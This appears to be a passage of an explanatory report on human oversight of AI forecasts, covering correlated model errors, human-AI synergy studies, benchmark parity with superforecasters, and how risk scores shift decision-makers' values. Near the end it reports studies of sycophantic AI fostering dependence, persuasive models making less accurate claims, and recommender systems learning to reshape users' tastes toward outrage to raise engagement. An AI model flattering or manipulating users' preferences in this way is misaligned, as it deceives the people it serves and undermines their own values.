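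In a larger experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele measured profit on 17,476 products at a chain of spare-parts shops where an algorithm managed the stock (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025). Letting the chain's merchants override the forecasts that went into the algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the machine. They also found that a more accurate forecast is not necessarily more profitable.

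### When everyone consults similar models

A group's average or median forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. If the members all consult the same machine, their errors may no longer cancel out.

Consulting the same machine can make most people's forecasts more accurate but their combined forecast less accurate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and five people guess 20, 60, 100, 150 and 400. Their average error is 94, but the median guess is exactly right. They then consult an assistant that tends to guess high, and change their answers to 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150 respectively. The average error falls to 40 and nearly everyone is closer to the right answer, but the median is now 140, which is 40 too high.

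Something like this may have happened to Schoenegger's participants. Leaving out the bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant reduced individual errors from 0.67 to 0.47, but the error of the group's median rose from 0.15 to 0.28. With the superforecasting assistant, the error of the group's median was only 0.11. When the bitcoin question was included, the overconfident group had the most accurate median of the three groups, so the researchers drew no general conclusion about crowds. Chakravorti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice also made individuals more accurate and the crowd less accurate.

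Consulting different companies' models would help if the models made different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now older models. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people.

A standard formula shows why the difference matters. If k forecasters make errors of similar size, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

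k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine council members whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.5 independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, nine members are worth fewer than 1.3 and three models are worth about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3, which the formula approaches only as the number of models grows without limit.

But the figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If two people who know nothing independently answer 40% or 60% at random, on questions that are equally likely to turn out either way, their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The range for people comes from earlier research, so it may not be comparable. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14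 percentage points on average.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus community's forecasts shortly before the launch with its forecasts from February 2023 onwards. The community had moved towards the models, but mostly because the models' forecasts and the community's later ones were both closer to what eventually happened. After allowing for that, the community's shift was only 0.23 percentage points for a 10-point gap between it and the models, which could easily be chance.

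This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. Their community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models (lower is better), so they had little reason to defer to the models. Most of them had also had only a few months to try ChatGPT by February 2023. People have a much better reason to copy today's AI forecasters, which rival the best humans.

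The models may have learned some of their errors from people. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of "yes" most on technology questions, by 25 percentage points, and the models overestimated it by almost exactly the same amount. Across five subjects, the correlation between human and model biases was 0.87. The correlation disappeared in later questions, and with only five subjects either result could be due to chance. If the resemblance is real, a model asked to check a person's forecast will sometimes repeat that person's mistake, as may have happened with Ming's Validators.

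Models can still improve a crowd by joining it as extra members. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises work by Abels and Lenaerts, who formed groups of 2 to 16 from people and language models. Mixed groups beat groups of only people or only models, because the models were individually more accurate while the people were more varied. A council whose members all started from the same model's answer would lose much of that variety.

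### Who gains, and do they learn anything?

In the forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the better and worse halves of the participants gained almost exactly the same amount. The researchers had expected weaker forecasters to gain most, because studies of consultants, customer-service staff and writers had shown that pattern. Poor performers in those studies apparently improved more because they substituted the machine's work for their own.

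That doesn't settle whether a machine helps good or bad forecasters more, because the researchers measured skill only roughly, with a few quick questions such as whether the price of petrol would pass a certain level. In the control group, the half rated more skilled had an average error only 0.06 lower than the rest on the main questions. That difference could be due to chance, so the quick questions may have barely separated good forecasters from bad ones.

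Ming's results fit the earlier pattern a little better. Among people without AI, scores on reasoning tests had a correlation of about 0.45 with forecast accuracy. Among people with AI, the correlation was only about 0.1, as one would expect if the model made up for some of the difference in ability. Taking other people's perspectives still correlated with accuracy, at about 0.32. These are correlations among a few dozen people, but they suggest that the people who forecast best with a machine won't always be those who forecast best without one.

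Much of the gain seems to come from copying the model's answers. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a "Socratic" model, which asked questions and refused to give answers. People who would otherwise have been Automators scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI, so the Automators' advantage seems to have come from the answers. Cyborgs were still accurate, scoring 4.2. They made up 30% of this group, compared with 21% of those with ordinary models, but such a small difference doesn't show that the Socratic model changed how people think. Participants disliked the Socratic model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

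Copying a machine's forecast can be reasonable. A council member who takes an accurate flood risk from a machine and then decides how much 40 homes matter is using human-judged prediction as intended. But someone who only copies won't notice when the machine is wrong, and won't get better at forecasting on their own. Neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor Ming took the assistant away afterwards to see whether people had improved.

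People seem to learn how far to trust the machine. In *Modern Centaurs*, Beese and Fahse (2023) followed participants who could change an AI system's sales forecasts. Their changes consistently made the forecasts less accurate. At first, participants underestimated the system and overestimated their own ability to improve its forecasts. They soon formed a higher opinion of the system and adjusted their behavior, and the combined forecasts improved. They apparently learned more about the system than about predicting sales.

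## How much accuracy is lost when a person decides?

People usually forecast better with a machine's help than without it. But the machine might have done better still on its own, and then letting a person decide loses accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, estimated this loss from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The researchers call it augmentation when the combination beats people alone, and synergy when it also beats the AI alone.

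Across 370 comparisons from experiments on very different tasks, people with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which allows results from different tasks to be compared.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two (g) |
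|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks could be chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons. The last two rows matter more to anyone choosing an overseer. When the machine was better than the person at the task, adding the person usually made the results worse, but a person who was better than the machine improved with its help.

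In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a council would with a flood forecast. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI, because the researchers knew from the results which of the two was better alone, while a real organisation has to guess. The experiments also scored people only on performance, so an overseer would get no credit for rejecting a plan to save 40 homes.

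In one set of experiments, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. The first task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The second was to classify pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%.

If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, exactly one of the two would be right on 48% of the reviews, and it would be the AI in about 69% of those cases. Someone who overruled the AI at random in 22% of those cases would be right 69% of the time overall, the same as the participants. On the same assumption, exactly one would be right on 36% of the birds, and people would have had to choose correctly in about 86% of those cases to reach 90% accuracy overall. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people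 who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

### Has better AI changed the result?

The loss showed early signs of disappearing. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same three researchers have since found a loss with newer systems too. In *AutoAnalysis*, a review limited to generative AI such as chatbots, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 the review covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Leaving out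 eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to g = −0.20.

The agents may have missed or misread some studies. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second agent, built on another company's model, checked the numbers from 30 papers and found none wrong. A bigger limitation is that the review includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments must have used models that are now out of date. If anything, more capable models would probably increase the loss, because AI would be better than people at more tasks.

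People might do better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Participants in the other papers had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Beese and Fahse's participants, who adjusted an AI system's sales forecasts, improved as they came to know the system. A sales manager finds out every week whether a forecast was right, but a council that builds a flood wall may wait decades to find out.

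### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Over-reliance means following a machine even when it is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found a clear case in data from an earlier experiment with 1,621 people. Some participants judged the sentiment of short texts or answered logic questions alone. Others did the same tasks after seeing an AI's answer and explanation, but couldn't discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than those who worked alone.

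The advice still helped on average, because the AI was right more often than not. But people got only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. They also differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how good their own judgement was. Someone who defers readily will look like a good overseer only when the AI is accurate, so success with one system doesn't guarantee success with the next.

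Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people chose whether an algorithm's forecasts or a person's would determine their pay. Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They had also seen its errors, and they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same error.

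An overseer who follows the AI more often will avoid some bad corrections but also accept more of its errors. Telling people to trust machines more, or less, therefore can't reduce both kinds of mistake. To reduce both, overseers need some way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

Conversation may help people and a model do better together than either does alone. In Riedl and Weidmann's main analysis, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people with GPT-4o did better than either. They changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of the questions and a right answer to a wrong one on about 9%. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% by itself, raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions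 that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying.

This is real synergy, but it may not carry over to forecasting. Someone who doubts a model's algebra can check it line by line and find any mistake. A council member who doubts a 2% flood risk can question the reasoning behind it, but can't check the number itself until there are many years of flood records.

### When a second forecast helps

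An organisation doesn't have to choose between the person's forecast and the machine's. It can average them, which helps if the two make different mistakes. Let h be the typical size of the person's error and m the typical size of the machine's, both measured from the true probability. Let r be the correlation between the errors, and suppose that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its mean squared error is

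(h² + m² + 2rhm) / 4

If h = 0.3 and m = 0.2, the person alone has a mean squared error of 0.09 and the machine alone has 0.04. When their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of 0.0325, which is better than the machine's. When r = 0.5, the average has 0.0475, which is worse. The average and the machine are equally accurate at r = 0.25. A person whose squared error is more than twice the machine's can therefore still improve the forecast, but only if their errors are different enough from the machine's.

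This gets harder as machines improve. The table keeps the person's typical error at 0.3.

| Machine's typical error | Squared error, machine alone | Squared error of the average if r = 0 | Averaging helps if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.0325 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0281 | −0.25 |

In the last row, the person helps only if they tend to guess too high when the machine guesses too low.

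Equal weights are a crude choice, though. With h = 0.3, m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, giving the person's forecast a weight of one seventh reduces the squared error to 0.0386, slightly less than the machine's error alone. But the right weight depends on h, m and r, and people who use a new AI system seldom know any of these.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies this problem from the perspective of a person deciding whether to use an AI's forecasts. If the person knows exactly how those forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them is useful. Byun and Wilder assume instead that the person can compare the AI's forecasts with their own but knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. This is realistic because getting a thousand forecasts from an AI is cheap, while checking whether they were right takes time and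 money.

They prove that the person can combine the two forecasts in a way that is certain to beat their own only if

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

Both symbols are covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together. γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.2. For an expert whose forecasts are only 10% noise, it must be below 0.05. The more errors the two share, the better the AI and the worse the person must be before the AI is safe to use. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation rather than complementarity. If the errors are unrelated or tend to be opposite, any δ above zero is enough.

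People and AI systems are likely to share errors because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes, they rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. Byun and Wilder found that the correlation between GPT-5's errors and people's was 0.963 on questions from ForecastBench and 0.216 on the results of 43 social-science survey experiments.

The first figure deserves little weight. Both errors depend on the same outcome, which inflates their correlation, as it did in Spiro's comparison of models. There may also be a mistake in how the data were coded. People's mean squared error was 0.514, more than twice what they would have scored by always answering 50%. Telling GPT-5 to reason like a contrarian cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216, but forecasts don't normally get much better when the forecaster argues against the obvious answer.

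In the survey experiments, which are more informative, people forecast better than GPT-5, with a mean squared error of 0.0104 against 0.0285. By the averaging formula, an equal mix of the two would have an error of about 0.0116. This is slightly worse than people alone, despite the low correlation between their errors, because GPT-5 was so much weaker. The contrarian instruction changed the correlation to −0.338, the only negative value among 12 combinations of instruction and task. With that instruction, Byun and Wilder's cautious method of combining forecasts reduced the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

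### Have machines caught up with the best forecasters?

Whether people can still improve a machine's probabilities depends on how accurate the machine has become. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reported that superforecasters clearly beat the best language model on 200 of the benchmark's questions in 2024. Superforecasters were still ahead in April 2026, but in July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that machines had matched them.

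The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to turn their reasoning into a final probability. A test comparing its accuracy with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data don't show a difference. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, since a real difference can easily go undetected in a small sample.

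Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is the main reply. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the benchmark needs a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

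Good Judgment also criticised the questions. Half of ForecastBench's questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms and are supposed to require judgement about unusual events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. But these include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is close to a dataset question, and few resemble the novel geopolitical problems that Good Judgment's clients bring to it.

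An AI can also do well on market questions by copying the market's price, which is already a good forecast. ForecastBench shows forecasters this price, and the predictions of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price itself, and none was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. When ForecastBench's own baseline models had no price to look at, they did little better than guessing 50% every time.

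However, copying the market price doesn't explain away the parity result, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to convincingly beating the price, and Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was very small. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 market questions, which 39 superforecasters answered once.

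The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better in September 2025 by putting the chance of a rate cut at 100% when the market had it in the low 90s. Doing this consistently would show skill, but one correct forecast is weak evidence. Going from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 if the event happens, and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't.

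Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The table shows how far ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots.

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
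| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points compare the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave the right answer a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points would mean 50.13% instead of 50%.

In mid-2025, Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval of 11.4 to 28.6 points for the professionals' lead, which was far too large to be chance. By spring 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gave an interval of −2.4 to 4.9, which includes zero. For the summer, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which is practically no evidence of a human lead.

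The best human forecasters may still be ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are much weaker than the leading ones. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so an organisation that picks a bot carelessly could still do much worse than good human forecasters.

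Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now close. The ForecastBench result alone would be weak support for that view, but Metaculus reached a similar result using current human forecasts on shared questions.

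### What people can still correct

Machines now forecast as well as superforecasters, which gives superforecasters a good reason to work with them. If both have a typical error of 0.2, averaging their forecasts helps whenever their errors aren't perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the squared error from 0.04 to 0.03. A skilled person's forecast is therefore still worth including, but better accuracy is no longer a reason to give a person the last word on the probability.

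Most overseers are not superforecasters. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public contest, a bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. Many of those people answered few questions, which lowers their ranking, but the bot also ranked 33rd against the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. This fairly simple bot was somewhat below the middle of a group of committed amateurs, and today's best systems are considerably better. A council member with no forecasting experience probably belongs in the last row of the earlier table, where averaging makes the machine's forecasts worse.

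An inexperienced forecaster can still improve the machine's forecast when they have information it lacks. The sales forecasters studied by Revilla and colleagues knew about promotions that were missing from the data. Similarly, a council member might know that the city's main pumping station has been out of order since spring. If the machine's 2% flood risk assumes working pumps, the council member should speak up. A feeling that 2% sounds low is a much weaker reason to change it, because an inexperienced forecaster's intuition is usually less accurate than the machine's forecast.

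Both benchmarks mostly leave out conditional questions. Machine predictions may have more errors for people to correct on these questions, but people may also be worse at answering such questions than they think.

### Time and the number of decisions

Human review also takes time, which limits how many forecasts people can check. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions but had its professionals answer only 99 of them. ForecastBench's superforecasters forecast in one round in 2024, while AI systems have since taken part in 33 rounds and answered up to 3,076 market questions each. In an August 2026 comparison by FutureSearch, a company that tests AI forecasters, every agent worked through about 600 questions within ten days.

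If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each forecast, checking the 600 that one agent makes in ten days would take 100 hours, or twelve and a half eight-hour days, so one full-time reviewer couldn't keep up with a single agent. At one minute each, the work would take ten hours, but a minute is hardly enough to find out what the machine has missed. If the city runs 20 agents and keeps one reviewer who spends ten minutes on each forecast, that reviewer will see about 4% of the forecasts over the ten days, even working every day.

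A slow review can also make a forecast worse, because the forecast goes out of date. Dominus measured this by comparing market prices from the day when ForecastBench forecasts were due with prices from ten days earlier. Over 3,175 questions, the newer prices had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older ones 0.0843. That difference of 0.0076 is larger than the 0.0047 between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. On questions like these, a person who takes ten days to review a forecast without looking at fresh evidence has to improve its score by 0.0076 to make up for the delay.

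## Do predictions leave human values unchanged?

Better forecasts help people only if they use them to pursue what they care about. The usual argument for having people judge machine predictions is that a forecast changes what a person believes an action will lead to (P), but not how they rank the outcomes (U). For example, a council member who learns that an embankment would leak may expect more flooding without changing their view of how much a flooded home matters. If U stays fixed while P gets closer to the truth, a person who uses the forecast well will on average choose actions that are better by their own standards, without anyone having to write those standards down or build them into a machine.

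The argument needs three premises:

- How much someone values an outcome doesn't depend on how likely they think it is.
- The display of a prediction doesn't decide which outcomes people take into account.
- Seeing predictions doesn't itself change what people value.

### Changing a policy without changing a value

Philosophers distinguish terminal values, things someone wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, things someone wants only for what they think those things will lead to. Most people value a flood wall only instrumentally, so its expected value can change when P changes, even if every U stays the same.

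Suppose a council member choosing between the two flood defences cares only about expected damage, and so supports plan A. A better forecast then raises plan A's estimated yearly risk from 2% to 3.5%, and its expected loss from 2 million to 3.5 million a year. Plan B's expected loss is 3 million a year, so the council member switches to plan B. An opinion poll would show that the council member's position on flood policy had reversed, even though they care about flooded homes as much as before.

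A study can find that AI changes people's political opinions without showing that it changes their values. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to language models about 707 political issues. The models that made the most factual claims per conversation tended to be the most persuasive. Claims about what a policy would do affect people's predictions. Much of this persuasion may therefore have left their terminal values unchanged. It could still mislead people, because the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

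A cleaner test would have people rank outcomes that are stated as certain. Suppose the council member ranks "no flood, 40 households displaced" below "one flood, nobody displaced" before reading a forecast, and above it afterwards. A new estimate of the chance of flooding can't explain that change, because each outcome already specifies whether a flood happens.

Even so, U may sometimes depend on P. People can come to want what they expect to get, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran a simulation using an existing economic model. It assumes that people gradually adopt preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy, while trying not to give up too much of what they like now. The paper didn't test this assumption on people, but if it holds, a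 forecast that the old quarter will probably be underwater in fifty years could make residents value it less.

### Risk scores and the weight people give to risk

People with stable values may still act on only some of them at a time. A forecast of one kind of harm could draw their attention to that harm and away from everything else at stake. Green and Chen (2020) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 people recruited online in the United States. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Both decisions involve more than risk. Detention takes away the liberty of people who haven't been convicted, and the loans exist to help people on low incomes who can't get affordable credit from banks.

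Within each setting, Green and Chen randomly showed some participants a computer's risk score for each case, in steps of 10% and without any recommendation. A score can change a decision just by changing someone's estimate of the risk, so comparing decisions with and without scores wouldn't have shown whether the scores also changed people's values. But asking the same people for both estimates and decisions would have drawn their attention to risk, whether or not they saw a score.

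About three quarters of the participants only made decisions, 30 each, while the others only estimated the risk, in 40 cases each. Green and Chen averaged the estimates for each case, separately for people who had and hadn't seen the score. They treated these averages as the risk that deciders in the same condition perceived, which let them compare decisions at equal levels of perceived risk.

The scores made people's estimates more accurate in both settings. They also changed what people decided at the same perceived risk.

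| Perceived risk | Detention rate, no score | Detention rate, score shown | Loan rejection rate, no score | Loan rejection rate, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

The loan results are more worrying. Seeing the scores lowered the average estimate of an applicant's risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, so participants should have rejected fewer people. Yet they rejected 23.1% with the scores and 22.1% without them. Green and Chen estimated by simulation that rejections would have dropped from 22.2% to 14.9% if the scores had changed only people's risk estimates. But the scores also made people more cautious about risk. Including that change raised the simulated rate to 23.2%, which cancelled the whole benefit that better forecasts should have brought to applicants.

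Green and Chen's fitted curves give a rough idea of how large this shift was. Without scores, participants were as likely to reject a loan as to approve it at a perceived risk of about 69%. With scores, that point fell to about 52%. Someone who maximises expected value is indifferent at the risk p for which

p × harm of a default = (1 − p) × benefit of a repaid loan

At that point the harm counts for (1 − p)/p times as much as the benefit. The ratio is about 0.45 when p is 69% and about 0.9 when p is 52%, so participants who saw the scores acted as if a default mattered twice as much.

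The same calculation makes the pretrial results look less like a change in values. The perceived risk at which participants were equally likely to detain or release a defendant was about 46% without scores and 45% with them. With scores, they separated defendants on either side of that point more sharply, but they may only have been applying the same standard more consistently. Even so, in the simulation the change widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

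The loan results have another possible explanation. The people who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy, so they may have relied on the scores more than the deciders did. If the deciders ignored the scores, their own risk estimates would have stayed near 38.5%, which would explain why their rejection rate stayed near 22%.

Green and Chen reply that participants rejected almost half of the applicants more often even though the scores had lowered estimates of their risk. They find it implausible that the scores raised deciders' estimates while lowering other people's. But if the scores had no effect on the deciders, chance alone would make about half the rejection rates rise. Applicants whose estimated risk fell furthest tended to fare better than the others, which is better evidence against the possibility that the scores had no effect. The deciders must have made some use of the scores,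 but they may have used them to rank applicants without lowering their estimates for all of them. Researchers could check by asking deciders for their own estimates after the last decision.

Participants didn't seem to notice that they were weighing risk differently. After making their decisions, they divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much a decision-maker should value each. In the loan setting, people who had seen scores gave slightly fewer points to the likelihood of repayment than people who hadn't (39.3 versus 41.0), a difference that could easily be chance. If the scores did shift people's priorities, they changed the values people acted on without much changing the values they professed.

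### What happens with real judges

Green and Chen had found similar results in a trial run in December 2019, but no later study appears to have repeated their design with judges or loan officers. They cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. That experiment couldn't show whether the judges had changed their estimates of risk or how much weight they gave it.

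Evidence from real courts suggests that risk scores have had little influence so far. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised trial in a real court, with a sample of 1,891, judges who received algorithmic recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates about reoffending didn't differ significantly from the control group's. Another study in the review found that the influence of such recommendations declined over time.

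This is weaker evidence against a shift in priorities than it looks, because a trial that records only decisions and their results can't rule out two effects that cancel each other. Anyone who compared only the rejection rates in Green and Chen's loan experiment would also have concluded that the scores had almost no effect.

Judges may also use scores to defend priorities they already have, rather than taking their priorities from the scores. Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they cited scores selectively to legitimise their decisions.

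Kentucky judges responded strongly when the state added a recommendation to a forecast they already had. They had been receiving a risk category for each defendant, based on a points system. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Just before the law, judges were releasing only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

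In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, since the risk information stayed the same. Lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off but, as McKay's account shows, did not change for those just above it.

According to Albright, the recommendation reduced the harm a mistake would do to the judge, because the legislature would now take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The judges' P hadn't changed, but the U they acted on had, because it included their own reputations. They may have valued defendants' liberty no more than before.

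McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put this kind of pressure into a formula. Let c be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and d the cost of releasing someone who then offends. A judge who minimises expected cost should release defendants whose risk is at or below

c / (c + d)

If c is 1 and d is 3, the threshold is 25%. If a judge who ignores a recommendation to detain also suffers a personal loss of 2 when the defendant offends, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. A judge who still puts the risk at 20% after considering all the information in the recommendation will now detain a defendant they would otherwise have released.

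McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that judges feel free to act on what they know. In their model, this can improve decisions even though judges get less information. But they point out that people can read a bare risk score as a recommendation. A doctor who sees a high score may feel obliged to order a test.

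A city could broaden a narrow flood forecast by also showing how many households each plan would displace. But no forecast can list every consequence, so whoever chooses what to list, even fairly, influences which values the city council acts on.

### Can AI change what people value?

None of these studies shows that a forecast changed anyone's terminal values, though experiments on AI advice come closer. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five. Before answering, participants read advice from ChatGPT, which argued for the sacrifice in some cases and against it in others. Their judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. The dilemma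 specifies who would live or die, so the advice probably didn't work by changing participants' predictions of the outcome.

Flattery can affect moral judgements too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on conflicts between individuals, with 1,604 participants. Those who received flattering responses from an AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering AI more and rated its answers more highly. The flattery may have changed their beliefs about who had behaved badly as well as their values.

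These experiments tested arguments, advice and flattery, but not neutral forecasts, which would give probabilities without taking a side. Green and Chen's scores came much closer to neutral forecasts, and people's stated priorities hardly changed. But their participants spent only about 19 minutes on the experiment. No study seems to have examined whether people who consult forecasts for years come to care about different things.

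### Systems that gain by changing their users

A system can also change what people like without presenting any arguments. Carroll and colleagues studied recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that users see. Developers increasingly train these systems to maximise engagement over a long period. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a system trained this way can increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

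Suppose a user who likes local history provides 5 units of engagement a day. Three days of political outrage, at 2 units each, would change their taste so that they provide 8 a day afterwards. Over ten days, showing them history yields 50 units, while changing their taste yields 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62. A system that maximizes only the next day's engagement would keep showing history, which yields 5 units rather than 2. A system trained on the ten-day total can learn to change the user, even without any concept of a preference, because training reinforces whatever sequence produces more engagement.

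Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users. They measured engagement in the usual way, by the preferences users had at the time. They also measured how much users would have valued the same content under their original preferences, and under the "natural" preferences they would have developed if they had seen random content instead.

| System | Engagement at the time | By original preferences | By natural preferences |
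|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
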